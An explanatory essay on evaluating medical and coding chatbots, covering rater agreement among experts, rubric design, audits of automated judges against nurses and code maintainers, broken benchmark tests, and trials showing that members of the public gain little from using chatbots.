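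People decide what ambiguous terms mean all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to do so to be useful. They worry more when a model does it, because one model may apply its reading to a huge number of cases, and there may be no identifiable person to give reasons or hear an appeal. Getting several models to agree would not solve the problem, since they could all share the same unexamined reading.

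Defining the terms reduces ambiguity, but borderline cases remain. One way to find them, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues take from content moderation, is to have a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. The hospital could try this with "appropriately urgent", or it could replace the phrase with "tells the patient to get medical help today" in cases where its doctors think that is the right advice. The hospital would still be making a choice, but staff could see it and object.

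### Fixed rules against expert judgement

For more than 70 years, psychologists have been collecting evidence against letting an expert settle whatever the criteria leave open. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. A clinician can weigh the information in their head, or a fixed formula can combine it. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

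*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) later supported this finding by combining 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The two were about equal in many studies, and clinicians did clearly better in only eight. More experienced clinicians had no special advantage. One likely reason formulas did better is that, unlike people, they always give the same answer to the same facts.

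A rubric with fixed points is also a formula, so these results support having nurses mark separate criteria and combining the marks with a fixed rule. But they do not show that a rubric is better than a nurse. The researchers checked the formulas against what later happened, such as whether prisoners broke parole, while HealthBench's weights are physicians' opinions about what matters. To claim the same advantage for its rubric, the hospital would have to show that the rubric's scores predict what happens to patients better than the nurses' verdicts do.

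Meehl also described a case in which nobody should follow the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The prediction is now clearly wrong, but the formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Taking clarithromycin with citalopram is the same kind of exception, and so is kidney disease in the patient who asked about a sore knee.

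Experts see too many exceptions to a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula made more wrong changes than right ones. The hospital could let nurses overrule a rubric only if they write down the fact that justifies doing so. A colleague can check "The patient takes citalopram" much more easily than "This reply feels wrong", though the second may be correct.

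Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters and nurses, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighters can meet both conditions when they judge whether a building is about to collapse. Long-range political forecasters meet neither. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, and that a person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another.

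A nurse can acquire this skill by phoning patients with chest symptoms and learning the same day what was wrong with them. Answering messages without ever finding out what happened may make a nurse more confident but no more accurate.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Expert judgement is also hard to use if the verdict depends on which expert gives it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages describing mental health problems of varying severity and collected 360 replies from four language models. After a 90-minute session practising with the rating scales together, the psychiatrists separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm. They did not know which model had written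 each reply.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between the raters or from error. It would be 1 if the replies varied and the psychiatrists always gave the same ratings. If it were close to 0, a single psychiatrist's rating would be almost no help in comparing one reply with another.

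For a single psychiatrist's ratings, the figure ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, where anything below 0.40 is poor by a common convention. For all factors together it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the figures to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is fair at best.

These figures can make the psychiatrists seem to disagree more than they did, because the statistic also falls when the replies are similar and there are few real differences to detect. Ratings were typically about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average on the five-point scale. This gap is modest, but it would matter if the hospital had to accept or reject each reply.

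The psychiatrists tended to agree least on topics where a mistake could do the most harm. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest over suicide and self-harm. In their detailed results, the average gap was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap was marginally larger, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

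The disagreement was systematic. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a reply states the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, because the AI cannot know a user's circumstances. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

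So the criterion had two meanings, as in the political-bias rubric, but here the researchers could find out which meaning people had chosen by asking them. They also found broader differences in outlook. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another considered whether the reply would encourage someone to seek help, and the third put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. An average of their ratings doesn't represent any of these views.

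Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have produced real agreement, since at least one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible view. That may be true of boundaries, but the study didn't test longer training or more precise definitions. It also had only three raters, all trained in the United States, who rated each reply once. The results show that qualified experts can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

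### VERA-MH and the gain from a narrower question

Clinicians agreed much more closely when they used *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. A language model plays users with different histories and levels of risk, and talks to the chatbot over many turns. The rubric has five parts: noticing possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI.

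The rater works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5. Each answer decides which question comes next. The questions in each part run from the most serious failure to the least. Once the rater finds a failure, its severity determines the rating for that part, and the rater moves on. A chatbot gets the top rating only if the rater reaches the end of the questions without finding a failure.

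Belli and colleagues report that clinicians using the rubric in an earlier validation study reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The psychiatrist study, which found 0.27, may have used a different statistic, and its raters judged different material, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

Part of the gain probably comes from better measurement. Belli and colleagues found that the step-by-step questions made clinicians agree more with one another. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts than on whether its empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. The choice of subject cannot explain the gain, since suicide was among the subjects on which the three psychiatrists disagreed most.

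But VERA-MH is also narrower, since it covers safety and leaves out whether the chatbot helps the user get better. It also settles in advance some of the matters on which the psychiatrists differed. For example, its part on AI's limits includes whether the chatbot reminds users of them, which is close to the stricter psychiatrist's standard. Clinicians can agree about whether a chatbot followed this rule even if they disagree about whether the rule is a good one.

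An experiment could separate the two effects by having the same clinicians judge the same conversations twice, once with the VERA-MH questions and once with an overall verdict on whether the chatbot had acted safely. If they agreed on their answers to the questions but not on the verdicts, the rubric would have made rating more consistent without resolving their disagreement about what counts as safe.

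Agreement between raters can't by itself show that a rubric measures the right thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that raters can agree perfectly about simulated conversations that don't resemble real ones. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. If VERA-MH's agreement of 0.77 is comparable with these thresholds, VERA-MH is consistent enough for testing a chatbot's safety but not for deciding by itself whether to release the chatbot.

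### Tests for choosing

The hospital can sort its messages into types, such as preparing for a scan, asking about a drug or reporting a new symptom, and apply four tests to choose a method for each type.

The most important question is whether a fact missing from the patient's message could reverse the verdict on the chatbot's reply. A nurse could take 50 old messages of one type, judge each reply without the patient's record, then open the record and see how often the verdict changes. If it never does, general criteria may be enough. If it changes because of something a doctor could have foreseen from the message, such as the need to ask which tablets the patient takes, the hospital should test the chatbot with case-specific criteria. If the decisive fact is only in the record, someone or something with access to it has to check the reply.

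Missing facts also make experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements physicians made using the benchmark's shared criteria. Physicians disagreed on 28% of replies when the conversation lacked information or was unclear, and on 13% when it was complete and clear, even where the medicine itself was uncertain. Supplying the missing facts should therefore help, but probably not much, because missing or unclear information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

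The next test is whether experts agree. Before writing a rubric, the hospital could have three nurses judge the same replies separately and then explain their disagreements. If they understood a word differently, the hospital can define it. If one noticed a fact the others missed, a new criterion may help. If they want different things from a good reply, as the psychiatrists did, the hospital has to decide which standard it wants and say so. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality, because an overall figure can hide the qualities on which experts disagree most.

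Agreement among experts is stronger evidence that they are right if they learn how their decisions turn out. Nurses who all believe a symptom is harmless may have had the same training. The hospital can check which of its staff hear what happened to patients, and how soon. It could send the others the outcomes of a sample of cases each month. Until it has such evidence, it should be cautious about treating the staff's overall verdicts as the correct answers, and give more weight to specific reasons that others can check.

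Finally, the choice depends on how much harm an error could do. If the chatbot gives the wrong opening time for the car park, the patient loses an hour, so general criteria and an occasional check by a person are enough. If it tells a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm to wait until Monday, the patient may die. For messages about chest symptoms, the hospital could use general criteria only to block drafts that fail them, and a nurse with the patient's record open would decide what to send. Nurses also make mistakes, which the hospital would have to count when comparing this arrangement with the alternatives.

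## Checking automatic grades against expert decisions

An automated judge can grade thousands of the chatbot's drafts overnight, but a nurse decides which drafts go to patients. Before the hospital relies on the judge's pass rate, it needs to know how many of the passing drafts a nurse would actually send. It can find out with an audit:

1. Draw a random sample of drafts that passed and another of drafts that failed.
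2. Mix in some replies that staff wrote, and hide both the writer of each reply and its automatic grade.
3. Have at least two nurses decide separately whether they would send each reply, and note the main reason if they would not.
4. Measure how often the nurses agree with each other.
5. Compare the automatic grades with the nurses' decisions, using the agreement between nurses as the baseline.

The baseline matters because experts often disagree, as the three psychiatrists did. If two nurses agree on 75% of replies and the judge agrees with each of them on 74%, the judge does about as well as another nurse would.

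A raw percentage can mislead when most replies are good. Two nurses who each accept 90% of replies at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these nurses agree on 85% of replies and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or 0.17, so their decisions are a weak standard for checking anything else.

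The staff's replies provide another baseline. If nurses reject three in ten of their colleagues' replies, rejecting three in ten of the chatbot's is no sign that the chatbot is worse.

### METR's study of code maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an audit of this kind for computer code. The audit used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model submits a change to a project's code, and a program runs tests to check whether it solves the problem. The maintainers who decide whether to accept changes in real projects also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

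METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know which changes came from AI, and they either accepted each one or asked for more work.

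The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although every one of them was already part of a project's code. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over small matters of judgement. METR therefore treated 68% as the equivalent of a perfect score and divided each AI model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

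Suppose 60% of a model's changes pass the tests and maintainers accept 34% of all its changes, a gap of 26 points. After the adjustment, acceptance rises to 50% and the gap shrinks to 10 points. In METR's results, the adjustment reduced the average gap across the five models from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

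The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. METR also notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller than 24.2 points.

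These calculations count every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, METR had the maintainers review the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems. They found that the tests had failed a valid change on only one of the 27 problems.

#### Why maintainers rejected changes

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes contained bugs or did not solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

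The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. On many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them but wrote poor code. Anyone looking only at test scores would have overestimated the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

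Maintainers' pickiness about style doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

#### How far the result carries

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so the 24.2-point figure should not be applied to them. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get review comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

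The review was also somewhat artificial. Maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests, which may have made them more trusting. METR asked them to overlook missing tests in the submissions, which favoured the AI models. Each maintainer reviewed different changes, so the study couldn't measure how often two maintainers would agree about the same change.

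METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading model at each date, so it is a poor basis for forecasts.

### Broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro

METR's maintainers found few good changes among those that failed the tests, but this is not true of every benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had found serious faults.

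The audit covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

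Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail for using a different design. Other tests checked too little, and incomplete solutions passed. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Its true ability could still be higher or lower than its score, because some faults raise scores and others lower them.

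An audit should include failing answers. If a hospital checked only the answers that passed, it would never notice a criterion that fails good answers. For example, a criterion that requires the words "call an ambulance" would fail "phone 999 now".

### FrontierCode and maintainers' standards

Another response to these problems is to build the experts' standards into the automatic grade. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this for code, made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and turned their reasons for accepting or refusing a change into grading criteria.

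Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, affect the score only if the change passes every blocker. Programs check the criteria they can, and a language model grades the rest.

One task required a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the other lines. The printed text was the same, so a test of the output would have passed. The change still failed a blocking requirement, because if someone later altered the function, the first line would behave differently from the rest.

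The writer of each task looks for weaknesses in the grading by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then checking whether a good but unusual one fails. To test its own rubric this way, the hospital could write a warm, fluent reply that misses an emergency and a blunt one that handles it well, then see which the judge scores higher.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug also fixes it in neighbouring code that the request didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth.

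In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. A change that passes every blocker can still lose marks on other criteria, so the share of the model's changes that pass is at least as high as the score and probably higher. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes.

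FrontierCode's grading is also still automatic, since no maintainer reads each new change. A blind review like METR's, by maintainers who did not write the criteria, would show how often they accept the changes that pass.

### Automated judges against specialists

The hospital needs to grade replies to patients rather than code, and studies differ on how closely automated judges match experts on written answers.

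In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as an automated judge in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions for each field and collected answers to each from two language models. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answers in dietetics, and ten clinical psychologists did so in mental health. GPT-4 chose between the same pairs of answers.

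| Field | Judge with specialists | Specialists with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health | 60% | 72% |

A coin toss would agree with the specialists half the time, so the judge was only 10 to 14 percentage points better than guessing. Telling it to act as an expert raised both agreement rates by four points, or one more agreement in every 25 questions.

The written explanations suggest why the specialists and the judge disagreed. The specialists rejected answers with outdated or harmful advice, such as one that gave someone a probable diagnosis based on vague symptoms. The judge often missed these faults. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists preferred answers that a worried client could absorb.

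A judge did much better in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks by the company Scale AI. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task. To choose a judge, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had two experts and three language models decide whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.605 and 0.603, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535.

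The two studies report different statistics, but they can be roughly compared by assuming that chance agreement in the 2024 study was 50%. The specialists' agreement with each other then converts to a kappa of 0.50 in dietetics and 0.44 in mental health, not far below that of the PRBench experts. The judge's agreement with the specialists converts to only 0.28 and 0.20. The studies therefore differ mostly in how well the judges matched the experts.

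One likely reason is that choosing the better of two answers requires a judge to notice and weigh everything that matters, including any harmful advice, whereas in PRBench an expert had already decided what mattered and written it down. Each criterion had to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to apply it. A judge can check whether a reply "asks which tablets the patient has started" without knowing why that question matters.

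GPT-4 was also older than any of the PRBench judges, and newer models may be better at spotting bad advice. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the most recent of the three PRBench judges, agreed least with the experts, so a hospital can't assume that a newer judge is better. The subject may also matter, since GPT-4 judged advice on dietetics and mental health, while the PRBench judges graded answers on law and finance.

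An evaluator could separate these causes by giving one judge the same answers twice, once to choose the better one and once to grade them with case-specific criteria. Until someone does this for patient messages, the PRBench result supports using a judge to apply detailed criteria that experts wrote, but not asking it whether a reply is good overall or assuming that a nurse would send every reply that meets the criteria.

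### Checking the experts first, then the judge

Poor agreement between an automated judge and an expert can mean that the judge is bad or that the standard is unclear. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (October 2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues propose a two-stage test to distinguish these causes. They work mainly at Forum AI, which builds such judges.

In the first stage, experts apply a written standard to the same answers without seeing each other's decisions. Their agreement must reach 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. If it is lower, senior experts look for the cause and rewrite the standard. They then freeze it so nobody can adjust it later to suit the judge.

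In the second stage, the judge grades answers that played no part in its development, and the researchers compare its decisions with the experts' final ones. The judge must score above 0.70 on a measure called F1. For a yes-or-no decision, F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's "yes" decisions that experts share, with recall, the share of the experts' "yes" decisions that the judge finds:

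F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on AI answers about the news, with two experts labelling each set:

| Decision | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
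| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The last row shows why the order of the stages matters. The judge met its threshold but the experts did not meet theirs, so the judge reproduces a standard that the experts apply too inconsistently. The hospital should rewrite such a criterion before relying on any grade based on it.

A judge that passes both stages may still do poorly on the decision a user cares about. When Goldfarb and colleagues combined the grades for individual sources into one sourcing score per answer, the correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. Judges that AI coding agents had built without expert guidance did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. That comparison favours the expert-guided judge because the agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one round of revision.

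A useless judge can also have a high F1. If 90% of drafts are acceptable, a judge that passes every draft has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, but never catches a bad one. The hospital should therefore also measure the false-pass rate, the share of unacceptable drafts that the judge passes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that this rate matters more than overall agreement, because a false pass puts faulty work into use while a false fail usually leads only to another attempt. In their experiment, a new rubric cut false passes from 17.3% to 11.5% with no significant change in overall agreement, though the improvement came from only three cases.

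### A worked audit

Suppose the automated judge passes 60% of the chatbot's drafts. The hospital draws 50 passing drafts at random, and two nurses review them blind, with a third settling any disagreements. They accept 35, or 70%.

With only 50 drafts, another sample could easily give a different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives this 95% interval, where *p* is 0.70, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96:

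(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval is about 56% to 81%. If the hospital reviewed 200 drafts and nurses accepted 140, it would narrow to about 63% to 76%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many reviews.

To estimate how many of all the drafts are usable, the hospital multiplies the two rates: 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42%. The interval for this figure is about 34% to 49%. The calculation assumes that nurses would reject every draft that failed. Out of 100 drafts, the results would then look like this:

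| | Nurses accept | Nurses reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Judge fails | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The judge and the nurses agree on 82 of 100 drafts, but the judge passes 18 of the 58 unacceptable drafts, a false-pass rate of 31%.

The zero in the table needs a separate check. If nurses reviewed 30 failing drafts and accepted none, as many as 11% of all failing drafts could still be usable, which would add four to five usable drafts per 100. If they accepted 3 of the 30, the best estimate of the overall share of usable drafts would rise from 42% to 46%.

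Suppose the nurses also accepted only 80% of the replies that staff had written. METR's adjustment would turn 42% into 53% (0.42 ÷ 0.80), meaning that the chatbot produces an acceptable reply about half as often as staff do. This makes for a fairer comparison between the chatbot and staff. The hospital should use the unadjusted 42% to plan the nurses' workload, because they will have to rewrite the other 58 drafts whatever their reasons for rejecting them.

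The average can also hide poor results on a dangerous type of message. For example, the nurses might accept 31 of 40 drafts on routine matters but only 4 of 10 about new symptoms. Ten drafts are too few for a reliable rate, since the confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The hospital should review more drafts about new symptoms before it relies on the judge's passes for them.

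## Checking test results against real use

A nurse who approves a chatbot's draft can't tell from it whether the patient will understand or follow the advice, and she may not notice what the patient left out. A chatbot can therefore do well in every check of its answers and still leave patients no better off. To find out whether it helps them, the hospital has to test the chatbot with the people who will use it.

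### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a test of this kind. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to deal with one or two medical scenarios as though they had come up at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

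The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

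On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group identified the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of identifying a relevant condition.

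The comparison with the control group is the most important result for the hospital, because its patients can already search the internet. A test of the models alone would have suggested that they could help patients a lot, at least in naming conditions.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. This shows how much information was lost when people described their situation to the chatbot and how much was lost when they used its replies.

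| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the chatbot's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The chatbot's score fell by 18 to 32 percentage points because it worked from a participant's messages instead of the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later.

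The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. One gave a participant in the UK the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain in almost the same words and got opposite advice. According to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the one who reported the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one with a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

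At least another 31 points were lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than if they had picked at random.

The two losses need different fixes. If patients leave things out, the chatbot should ask more questions. If they can't tell which of its suggestions matters, it should make fewer suggestions and say clearly what to do.

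### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

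Simulated patients did not reproduce real people's results, although testing with them seems closer to real use. The researchers repeated the experiment in 300 conversations with a language model playing each participant. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

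Simulated patients did not reliably do well on the same scenarios as real people. The relationship was weak for choosing an action and absent for naming conditions, so the simulation would have been a poor guide to which scenarios needed attention. A hospital could correct for simulations that were too optimistic overall, for example by subtracting 25 points, but that would not fix this mismatch.

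One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient from a list of symptoms tends to report them clearly and read the whole reply, which a worried person may not do. Evaluators can make simulated patients less helpful. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) changed only the patient's manner and kept the medical facts of the case the same. The model being tested asked focused questions and correctly diagnosed heart failure when the patient mentioned the telling details first, but it asked generic questions and got the diagnosis wrong when the patient was vague. Simulating vague patients can expose a weakness with little effort, but only a comparison with real conversations would show how common it is.

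### Newer models and newer studies

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Current models are far more capable than the three they tested, so the hospital can't apply the trial's percentages to a chatbot it might buy today. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people would benefit more from using them. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who took part in the research answered the objection that the models were old by saying that studies of newer ones suggest the same problems.

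Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. Even without users involved, they found no overall improvement with newer models. The most accurate was o1-mini, at 74%. All 22 are older than today's leading models.

Interviewing patients can help a chatbot get information that they would otherwise leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised study, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot. Users led the conversation in one version of the chatbot, while the other four versions drew out more information before giving a final list of possible conditions. The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses that some participants reported getting from a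 doctor or other health professional. The four interviewing versions included the reported diagnosis among their top five conditions in roughly 72% to 78% of cases, significantly more often than the user-led version.

The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors could not ask their own questions. The results show that a chatbot can draw out much of what patients would otherwise leave out. But the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what participants concluded from it. Users still have to decide which of the five listed conditions matters, and many participants in the earlier trial got this wrong.

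Researchers have also begun to test chatbots with real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before their appointments. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better off. With only 98 patients, it could also easily have missed a rare but dangerous error.

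None of these newer studies compared what members of the public decided to do after using a current model with what people without a chatbot decided to do. Without such a trial, nobody can say how much of the gap remains.

The hospital plans to have nurses read the drafts, but professionals can also get less from an AI system than its scores would lead you to expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, it improved their decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three. The hospital therefore can't assume that a nurse working with a chatbot will do better than either would alone.

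### Testing a chatbot with its users

The hospital could run a smaller version of the trial. It would recruit volunteers who resemble its patients and give each one a scenario for which doctors had already agreed on the right action. Half the volunteers would write to the chatbot, with a nurse checking its drafts, and half would use whatever the hospital offers now. The hospital would then compare how many in each group chose the right action.

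A study comparing a medical chatbot's test results with real use should record what the chatbot advises when it has all the facts, what it advises in the actual conversation, and what the volunteer then decides to do. If the results are poor, these records help locate the problem. For example, when a patient says her chest "feels a bit odd", the chatbot might be able to identify her two drugs as dangerous together but never ask what she takes. Or it might tell her to get help today, but only in the fourth paragraph of a reply she stops reading after the second.

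*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first message and a case a doctor could assess. It suggests looking at whether the chatbot asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, allows for uncertainty when it judges urgency, and leaves a useful record for the clinician who takes over. A nurse could check all of these in a transcript. *Hx2Dx* (2026) distinguishes wrong diagnoses where the model never obtained the decisive finding from those where it obtained the finding but misread it.

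If 45% of the control group and 55% of the chatbot group would choose the right action, the hospital's trial needs about 390 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A pilot with 20 people can reveal confusing wording, but it is too small to show that the chatbot helps.

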